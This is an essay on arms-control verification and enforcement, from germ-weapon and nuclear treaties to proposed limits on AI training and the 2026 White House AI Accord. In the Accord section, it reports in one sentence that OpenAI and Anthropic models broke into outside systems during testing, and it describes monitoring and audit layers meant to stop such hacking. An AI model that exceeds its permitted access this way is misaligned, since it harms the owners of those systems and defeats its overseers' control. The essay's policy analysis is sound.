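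The US government also had reason to worry about who else might acquire germ weapons. The CIA had reported in 1964 that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles to making some kind of chemical or biological weapon. Some disputed the view that germ weapons were useless. The US Army had tested them extensively on land and at sea, and by its own calculations it had solved the problems of a large-scale attack.

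Britain had already proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone, because gas was harder to agree on. The result was the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Researchers need dangerous germs to test vaccines, so whether a laboratory is complying can depend on its purpose.

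The treaty has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Nixon was privately dismissive of the treaty, according to Bidgood and Revill. He had already decided to scrap the American weapons, so he had little to lose if the treaty's checks were weak.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, began a large expansion of its germ weapons programme around the time it signed. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that also made civilian medicines and vaccines. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000. The higher figure comes from Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. He also said one plant,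 at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war had come. Soviet scientists also worked on plague and smallpox.

The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. After the Cold War, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. On a single day, most of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site, which contaminated meat could not explain.

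The United States had reached that conclusion much earlier, and in a 1984 report it publicly accused the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive programme, as Ford recounts in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020). But in the same report it also accused the Soviet Union of helping to use toxins as weapons, including the "yellow rain" reported in Laos and Cambodia. Meselson and other scientists later found that samples of yellow rain consisted largely of bee droppings. Outsiders struggled to tell a well-founded accusation from a weak one when the evidence for both was ambiguous and partly secret.

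Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in 1989 and revealed how big the programme was. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw suspicious equipment, including a chamber that seemed designed for testing explosions, but their hosts kept denying everything. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

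Even so, American officials could not establish whether the Soviet programme had ended. In their 2005 report, they judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In 2010 they said they had no sign that Russia's research at the time was for forbidden purposes, but in 2020 they still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted everything left from the Soviet programme. In 2021 they again said that Russia had an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

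The United States had destroyed its biological weapons stockpile by 1973, so the Soviet Union did not need to cheat to match a cheating rival. But Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the American renunciation was a trick, and because the treaty had no checks, they had no good way to find out.

### The failed inspection protocol and the talks of 2026

From 1995 to 2001 the parties negotiated a protocol to add verification to the convention. The final draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits and allow investigations of suspicious sites. In July 2001 the United States rejected it. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat but would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. A few weeks later *The New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ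 bomb for defensive research and planned to produce a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Inspectors would have had trouble judging whether such projects were legal.

Wan and colleagues blame "major powers" for blocking the protocol, while the Congressional Research Service mentions only the American rejection. Only the United States openly rejected the whole text, and many of its European allies wanted to continue. But China, Iran, Russia and others objected to parts of the draft, and the talks needed consensus. Because the United States rejected the text, these governments never had to say whether they would have signed it.

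Verification did not return to the formal agenda until 2022, when the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the group's August 2026 meeting in Geneva, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of a draft report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while most other delegations broadly supported the draft's direction. The United States also questioned wording about "legally binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as a particularly difficult issue. Some states want easier access to biological technology, and others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help someone make weapons.

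The group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a full review of the treaty in 2027. Even if it succeeded, inspections would still be a long way off. On verification, the draft proposes another working group, and delegates had not settled whether it could even discuss legally binding arrangements. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

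Some delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events considers the Geneva Protocol an obvious choice because its scope would cover investigations of alleged use. The UN secretary-general can already send experts to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks, under procedures from 1989. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of those procedures, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026). A review could update the procedures, but it would also give governments that dislike such investigations a chance to restrict them.

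CBW Events argues that the convention has had an underlying success, because germ weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. It is hard to say how much credit it deserves, since the governments that joined may have had little use for germ weapons anyway, just as Nixon's advisers thought the United States did. Still, the convention gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev over the Soviet germ weapons program, which would otherwise have been his own business. It also made the Soviet weapons less useful, because the Soviet Union could not openly threaten anyone with an arsenal it denied having.

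### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for use in battle. Eight days later Gorbachev announced similar cuts. These pledges and later additions to them, together called the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, had no joint text and required no vote in a legislature. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, describes them as politically rather than legally binding, and as non-verifiable. The main pledges on tactical weapons, as Bidgood and Revill list them, were:

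| Where the weapons were | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Ground forces | Destroy all artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all artillery shells, short-range missile warheads and nuclear mines |
| Ships and attack submarines | Withdraw all, destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some and store the rest |
| Naval aircraft based on land | Withdraw all, destroy many and store the rest | Store the weapons centrally and destroy some |
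| Air-defence missiles | No pledge | Withdraw all, destroy some and store the rest |
| Air force bombs | No pledge | Offered to put them in storage if the United States did the same |

The United States brought home its nuclear artillery shells from Europe and South Korea and eventually destroyed about 2,000 shells and short-range missile warheads. It kept some bombs in Europe. It also stored nuclear cruise missiles for its submarines until 2010, when it decided to retire them, according to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*.

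The Soviet cuts were probably much larger, but nobody outside Moscow could measure them. Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to more than 21,000. Russia later said it had cut the total by three-quarters and moved the remaining warheads into central storage on its own territory. Without an agreed starting figure, other governments could not check the three-quarters figure, even if they could count the warheads that were left.

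Both governments had other reasons to make these cuts. An attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. He also wanted to save money, and was ready to go ahead even if Gorbachev did nothing. The US Navy already wanted to get rid of nuclear cruise missiles on its surface ships. A Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save about 11 billion roubles. Sokov and Potter say that Moscow's main concern was control of the tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus, where Soviet authority was weakening. Bidgood and Revill are less sure that such worries influenced the Soviet response. Either way, warheads in restless republics were a danger to the Soviet government, which gave it a reason to remove them even without American pressure.

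Whether Russia kept its pledges remains in dispute. In 2020 the United States assessed that Russia was not keeping all of them, because it still had nuclear warheads for its ground forces' short-range missiles, which could also carry conventional warheads. Ford, who reports this finding, was a State Department official arguing for stricter verification at the time, but another American official had made a similar complaint in 2006. Russia has denied breaking its pledges and has also called the initiatives goodwill gestures rather than obligations. Satellites can photograph the missile launchers but cannot show whether a bunker holds nuclear warheads for them.

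### When restraint without verification fails

Fear of retaliation in kind deters an attack only if the victim can retaliate and knows who attacked. Ethiopia could not retaliate, and Iran had little ability to do so when Iraq attacked it with gas in the 1980s. The victim of a biological attack may not even know it was attacked.

This fear also prevents use much better than it prevents possession. During the Second World War the United States alone made more than 100,000 tonnes of chemical agents, largely so that it could retaliate in kind. A state can respond to its rival's secret production by building the same weapon, but only if it finds out. The Soviet germ weapons programme grew for years while the United States had no such weapons.

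A weapon's low military value restrains states as long as every government that could build it agrees that the value is low. American and Soviet leaders considered germ weapons in the same years and reached opposite conclusions. The American decision to give them up may have made them more attractive to Moscow, which could then hope to be the only superpower with such an arsenal. New technology can also change a government's assessment. At the Geneva talks in August 2026, the chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, drew attention to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

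Parallel cuts can last as long as both governments want them. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him, but Reagan's government still wanted to test new warheads and refused. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987. After 1991 Russia's conventional forces declined, which gave it more reason to keep short-range nuclear weapons. The United States also changed its mind and is now developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its submarines.

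The last American-Russian treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026. Russia had offered to stay within the treaty's ceilings for at least another year. In the study by Bidgood and Revill, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in March that this pledge still appeared to be holding to some extent. The pledge may be another case of a state promising not to do something it had no immediate plans to do.

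Concern for reputation restrains a government that expects others to find out what it has done and believe the evidence. The Soviet leaders could hope that neither would happen, and their story about contaminated meat survived for more than a decade. A taboo can work without risk of exposure, because people who think a weapon is wrong may refuse to use it or work on it. But it does little to protect people whom the attacker does not regard as equals, and a government can get around it by telling its scientists that the enemy is doing the same thing, as Alibek's superiors told him.

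Even then, some of those scientists may have doubts. Pasechnik told the British that he had come to dread what he was helping to build. A programme with tens of thousands of employees is more likely to include someone like him than one with fifty.

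## What happens after a breach is found

Soviet germ weapons stayed hidden for years, but in other cases governments knew about a breach and still had no response that the violator feared. The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. American officials were arguing about how to detect a secret Soviet nuclear test, and Iklé thought they had paid too little attention to what the United States would do if it detected one.

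*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) sets out Iklé's argument and asks how well it still holds. The argument is that a government thinking of cheating considers both how likely it is to be caught and what would happen if it were. Good inspections will not deter it if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would restrain a cautious government more than an adventurous one, and that the injured state might not want to risk its other policies over a breach that had already happened. That left military responses. He had distinguished between measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement and those that go further in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), a RAND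 Corporation study.

Restoring the balance is a weak deterrent, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected, and others detect it with probability p. If they respond only by catching up, the cheat ends up roughly where it would have been without an agreement, so its expected gain is (1 − p)G. That is positive unless detection is certain. Iklé described the cheat's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the others also impose a penalty P, cheating stops paying only when

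P ≥ G(1 − p)/p

With an 80 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to be a quarter of the gain to deter a breach. At 50 percent it has to equal the gain, and at 20 percent it has to be four times the gain.

This is slightly too pessimistic, because a state caught cheating also loses the benefits of the agreement. In Coe and Vaynman's model, that loss is the only punishment, and it can be enough to deter cheating. But the prospect of returning to an arms race will not deter a state that never valued the agreement much.

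Penalties also burden the state that imposes them. Iklé wrote of a "double sacrifice", in which the injured state has to spend more on defence and accept a more dangerous military competition. It also has to act quickly. If a secret programme needs two years to produce a useful force and the other side notices after one, that side has only one year left to confirm the evidence, persuade allies and mount an effective response.

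Roberts thinks treaties with many members have made it harder to respond to a breach, because a member may not act against cheating that doesn't threaten it. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Many allies had also come to distrust American evidence, partly because of the "yellow rain" accusations. Roberts suspects some governments disputed the evidence because that was more convenient than joining in a punishment.

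### Protest and withdrawal: the INF Treaty

The mildest response is a protest. A private one gives the violator a chance to stop without embarrassment. But a protest needs detail to be persuasive, and that detail reveals what the accuser's intelligence services can see.

The United States faced this choice over a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. By the American account, Russia first fired it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles not intended for use on land. It then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Either test could have been legal alone, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile ground-launched missile of forbidden range.

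American officials raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia in 2014. Russia denied the accusation and asked for details. Washington did not publicly give the missile's Russian name until late 2017, after Russia had begun deploying it. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and in August 2019 it left the treaty, six years after its first complaint.

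Withdrawing from the INF Treaty let the United States build the same kind of missile as Russia's 9M729, and it tested one 16 days later. But the withdrawal also left Russia with no legal reason to limit or hide the 9M729. Ukraine says Russia has been firing the missile at it since August 2025.

Russia's violation was only one reason the United States withdrew, though Trachtenberg (2025) names it as the reason in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. President Trump also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned, so the United States might have withdrawn even if Russia had complied.

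Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, concludes that worthwhile limits with Russia or China are impossible, because both want to overturn the order the United States wants to preserve. Opponents of arms control have often cited Iklé to support that view. Iklé was gloomy, but he meant his question as a practical one, and he later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

### Matching the breach: New START

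A state can also stay in an agreement but stop observing the part that the other side has broken. This works only if the state has a use for what that part prohibited. In 1915, Britain was able to respond to German gas attacks with its own gas within five months. The United States had little reason to respond to Soviet germ weapons by making its own, since it had already decided they were not worth having.

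New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia openly refused to let them resume, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach. The next month Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, although his government said it would keep to the numerical limits.

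The United States called the suspension legally invalid and gradually matched it. It stopped sending Russia its twice-yearly figures on American forces, then stopped most notifications about where its missiles were and cancelled the visas of Russian inspectors. It said it would reverse these measures if Russia complied, but Russia did not. Russia had already decided it could manage without the information the United States was withholding.

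The United States could have gone further and loaded extra warheads onto its missiles, but that would have broken the limits it wanted Russia to respect. Those limits held fairly well without inspections. American officials judged that Russia stayed close to the warhead limit and may have gone slightly over it for parts of 2024. They could not be sure because they could not count the warheads by satellite.

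New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. Putin had offered to keep to its ceilings if the United States did the same. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never formalized it, and when the treaty lapsed he called for a new and better one. The two governments did agree to reopen high-level military contacts. Without a treaty, the United States had only Russia's promise, which it had to check from a distance.

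### Sanctions and force: Syria

Sanctions put more pressure on a violator, but they also hurt the exporters and banks of the country that imposes them, and the violator can get around them by trading with countries that haven't joined. They sometimes help. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States with North Korea in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in shifting its leaders' position.

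In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus, Syria, more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States prepared to bomb Syrian government forces. Under that threat, and with Russia mediating, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans possession of chemical weapons. The convention has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries shipped them out and destroyed them.

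Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. A joint UN-OPCW team found that government forces had attacked with chlorine in 2014 and 2015, and with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia and China vetoed sanctions in the Security Council, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase after Khan Shaykhun. A year later, after a chlorine attack in Douma, it bombed three more sites with Britain and France. In 2021 the OPCW's members took away Syria's vote.

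The 2013 threat achieved much more than these later punishments. It was large, it came before Syria had decided what to do, and Russia helped arrange a way out. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 were brief, and a government fighting for survival could absorb them. Reports of gas attacks became rarer after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government was also winning the war. Inspectors got the chance to search for the rest of the arsenal only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

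States can also use force against the forbidden programme itself. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, though it had planned the attack long before, and the United States followed. The bombs did far more damage than the worm. But Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors lost track of its highly enriched uranium, so the attackers knew less about what was left.

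### Managing breaches or punishing them

All these cases involve deliberate violations, or accusations of them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that such violations are uncommon and that governments should not design treaties around them. It attributes most apparent breaches to ambiguous treaty language, some governments' inability to carry out what they promised, and the time that large social or economic changes take.

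They give three reasons why states usually comply. First, ministry officials don't have time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty each week, so they follow the established rule, and a colleague who proposes breaking it has to make a strong case. Second, the treaty probably suits the state reasonably well, since its own departments spent years negotiating the text. Third, officials, like other people, generally feel that they ought to obey the law.

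Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that this general tendency to comply is an assumption that nobody could prove with statistics. They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. On that assumption, they recommend clearer rules, bodies that can settle disputes over interpretation, help for governments that lack the means to comply, and openness about what everyone is doing. They regard sanctions as costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect.

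Downs and colleagues were answering this school when they argued that most treaties require little. SALT II, the superpowers' 1979 arms agreement, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. When governments have taken on more demanding obligations, as in world trade, they have usually also strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade rules, a country could block approval of retaliation against itself, and members authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, founded in 1995, made approval almost automatic.

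The size of the penalty is also disputed. The violator must lose at least as much as the violation was worth to it, but the penalty does not have to match the harm done or take the same form as the offence.

The naval treaty of 1922 offers evidence for both sides. Downs and colleagues point to two American aircraft carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, that weighed nearly 36,000 tons when the limit for converted ships was 33,000. American officials relied on another clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection against air and submarine attack, but it was debatable whether that clause applied to these ships. Chayes and Chayes have this kind of dispute in mind. But ambiguity does not explain a Japanese cruiser that was 20 percent over its announced size. Even when American officials knew or suspected that Japan was cheating, domestic politics kept them from responding effectively.

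The two schools make different predictions about a demanding limit on AI, such as a ceiling on training well below what companies already plan. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most of the problems would come from unclear wording and weak administration. Governments would argue about whether to count the computation used to refine a model after its main training run, or how to treat a data centre that was half built when the treaty took effect. Some would find they knew little about what their own companies were doing. A technical commission with the power to interpret the rules could settle much of this, while threatening sanctions early would only make members secretive.

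If Downs and colleagues are right, such a commission would not be enough. A state that expected a decisive military or economic lead from one forbidden training run would have a very strong incentive to cheat, and the penalty would have to be at least as large as the expected gain.

The second prediction looks stronger for a limit that really constrains states. Chayes and Chayes allow for deliberate violation when circumstances have changed greatly since the bargain, and AI changes circumstances every few months. Still, the disputes they describe would come first and would affect enforcement, because a government can't credibly threaten a severe penalty for crossing a line if nobody agrees where the line is. Speed would matter too, because a frontier training run lasts weeks or months, whereas the United States took six years to go from complaint to withdrawal over the 9M729.

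### Sabotage as enforcement for AI

One proposal relies on sabotage instead of a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and say it already roughly describes the great powers' position. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

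The threat would rise in stages, starting with spying on the rival's project. A state could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the building. To keep this arrangement stable, the three recommend that governments tell each other in advance what would provoke an attack, build large data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection so that nobody destroys a harmless project by mistake.

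Critics, including the RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr and the researchers Wildeford and Delaney, doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a government would have to sabotage an AI project before the rival succeeded, based on an estimate of how close the rival was. No obvious point separates an ordinary commercial model from a bid for dominance, and a rival could advance in steps too small to be worth going to war over.

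It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a power cut may lose them only the work done since the last copy. Destroying the chips would delay them longer, but a rich state could spread its chips over many sites or put them underground. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state, and a government that expected such an attack might hide its projects, speed them up or strike first.

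Hendrycks has replied, in an article with Adam Khoja, that deterrence never required a precise line or perfect information, because a serious risk of attack can restrain a government. This is partly right, since nuclear threats worked under a good deal of uncertainty. But that uncertainty was mostly about whether the other side would retaliate, while here a state could also be wrong about whether there was anything to retaliate against. The most believable threat is quiet interference with computers, but a rival can also repair that damage most easily.

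In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people, published a draft treaty backed by the threat of force. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned AI training above a stated number of operations. If there were credible evidence that a state was breaking the ban, other states could impose measures such as trade restrictions and, if those failed, move on to cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on the hardware. States that refused to join or withdrew could face the same measures.

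This repairs one weakness of the sabotage proposal, because everyone would know in advance what was forbidden and a monitoring scheme would supply evidence. It also addresses the problem with the INF Treaty, which no longer bound a state that withdrew. The coalition could probably carry out its threats against a small state. It would have more trouble acting against the United States or China, because a principal enforcer would be the accused or its protector, as happened in the Security Council over Syria. If one of the two cheated, the other would again have to choose between tolerating it and risking a nuclear war, though with a better legal case and perhaps more allies.

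### The White House Accord

The American government has so far asked much less of its own AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during testing, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The Accord is between a government and companies, so it is not an arms-limitation agreement, and it does not limit the size or capability of models. But it is an example of a promise with no consequences for breaking it.

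Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of the text, which asks each company for "four layers of controls and audits". The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, such as in cybersecurity or biology, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

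Each company arranges its own checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides for no common auditor or testing method, and PYMNTS reports that companies need not publish the results. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and its competitors and the public might not learn what the auditor found.

Connor Martin used to negotiate security agreements with companies for the US Treasury, agreements that by law had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he applies the same standard to the Accord. Its central sentence says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise. The firmer word "will"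 appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly about standards. (The closing lines do call the companies "committed" to the controls, which is firmer than "should" but still sets no date or measure.)

Martin's larger objection is that safety work competes with more capable models for staff and computing power, and the Accord doesn't make neglecting it any more expensive. Other critics focused on the definitions. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, as saying that companies could "define what counts as safety". Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* cites Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI regulation, who observed that the text neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor offers a way to measure them.

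Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised its "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a more specific case for it, saying it was significant that the leaders of every major American lab had accepted several layers of audit and review (The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been calling for regulation, signed but told reporters that the Accord was only "a start".

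One can reasonably argue for a weak pledge as a first step. Chayes and Chayes observe that governments unwilling to accept strict rules may settle for a loose agreement. People then dismiss it as the lowest common denominator, but Chayes and Chayes note that it can be the beginning of more serious attention to the problem. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Its regular meetings could produce standards for a later law to adopt. Martin also thinks Trump's signature might signal that the government would not prosecute the companies under competition law for working together on safety, something Amodei had asked for.

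The pledge has already become more definite. On 3 December the companies met administration officials and accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, whereas they could not check the earlier promise to believe in audits. But the commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no date by which to finish their work.

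The history of such pledges is less encouraging. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, which Martin considers more detailed than the Accord. The Accord, signed three years later, is another first step. The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord gives them no reason to sign now, since a company loses nothing by staying out.

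## Which states have to take part

States can stay out of a treaty, just as Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House Accord. A limit only needs to include the states that could make what it forbids and would gain enough from doing so to worry the others. Switzerland, for example, was not invited to the Washington naval conference because it was not going to build battleships.

China and France never joined the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France went on testing there until 1974 and China until 1980. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union still kept to the ban, because they were so far ahead that French and Chinese tests didn't threaten them. They were less willing to tolerate each other's tests. When the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in testing in September 1961, before the ban, the United States resumed its own tests two weeks later.

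### More members, more difficulty

Suppose each member of an agreement has a 95 percent chance of keeping to it for ten years. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody breaks it is 90 percent with two members, 77 percent with five and 36 percent with twenty. Real governments watch each other, so these figures are only a rough guide. Punishing a violator also becomes harder to organise as membership grows.

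Equal ceilings that satisfy two rivals may not satisfy three. The Arms Control Association's *The Three-Competitor Future* asks how the United States could avoid an endless nuclear race if Russia and China each tried to match it. Suppose the United States wanted as many warheads as the other two combined, while each of them insisted on matching it. If all three had 1,000, the United States would want another 1,000, and once it had them the others would want 2,000 each. All three could be satisfied only if none had any warheads. CISAC's *Arms Control Is Not Dead Yet* recommends separate, parallel talks with Russia and China. Those would be easier to run than a three-way negotiation, but the totals agreed in each would still have to be compatible.

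Negotiators also have to decide whether to wait for reluctant states. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, all of them countries that had nuclear reactors when diplomats drafted it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines needed ratification by any 40 countries, and it took effect within 15 months of opening for signature.

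### The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or comes close. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, and those that fail to explode stay on the ground, where they can kill people later, as mines do. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 ban members from using, making, storing or transferring these weapons. About 165 states joined the first and 112 the second. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas joined neither. Members have to report on their stocks every year, but neither treaty has an inspectorate.

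Supporters argue that the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster bombs changed the behaviour even of states that did not join, by stigmatising the weapons and shrinking the market. There is some evidence for this. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, when the campaign for a ban was beginning, and stopped making them in 1997. It laid almost none after the Gulf War of 1991. The last American manufacturer of cluster bombs stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013.

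But the United States gave up little through its restraint, because it mostly fought abroad and on the offensive, where mines would have got in the way of its own troops. Once these weapons became useful again, the restraint weakened. Russia laid enormous minefields in Ukraine after invading it in 2022. The United States sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and agreed to send anti-personnel mines in 2024, a year in which recorded casualties passed 6,000. Ukraine was a party to the mine ban, which doesn't let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war. In 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty doesn't provide for.

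Five other members, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, announced in 2025 that they would leave the Ottawa Convention altogether. Duerr quotes them as saying that their armed forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" about new weapons. Lithuania had already left the cluster munition treaty that March, saying it needed "a full spectrum of defensive tools". Withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention takes six months, so the three Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February.

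The five states that withdrew from the Ottawa Convention all border Russia. The Hague declarations stopped applying when a state that had not joined them entered a war, but the Ottawa Convention binds its members whoever the enemy is. As a member, Finland could not have laid mines along its 1,300-kilometre border against an army that was free to use them. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the convention. Its border is far shorter, though its government also argued that the stigma against mines was worth preserving.

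A ban can evidently do some good without the great powers if members benefit from their own compliance. A country that clears its fields of mines makes its farmers safer even if China keeps its stockpile. But the main purpose of a ceiling on AI training would be to stop anyone from building models above a certain size. If 160 states accepted a ceiling and the United States and China refused, nearly all the companies at the frontier could carry on as before, because they are American or Chinese.

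### Limits between unequal rivals

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, argues from history that the American lead makes a limit on both countries unlikely. He says that rivals have signed two-party strategic limits only when they were roughly equal, or when the weaker one decided it couldn't win the competition and accepted poor terms before they got worse. He finds no case of unequal rivals agreeing to anything that took away the leader's overall advantage or held back the other side's development.

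Most of the nuclear treaties fit the claim. New START set the same limits for each side, as the Quincy Institute notes, and so did SALT II and START I. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 fits the other half of the claim. Russia's arsenal was shrinking with age, so Russia had reason to want any limit on the American arsenal, even a high one. It signed five months after the United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. New Paradigms Forum's *Leveraging Strength into Peace* takes this as a sign that Russia was less angry about the withdrawal than it later claimed.

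The ABM Treaty itself fits the argument less well. Mahmood cites its equal caps, but Soviet leaders feared American missile-defence technology more than the Americans feared theirs, so the United States accepted a limit on a technology in which it had the better prospects. It gave up less than it seems, though, because the Senate had come within one vote of refusing to fund the American system.

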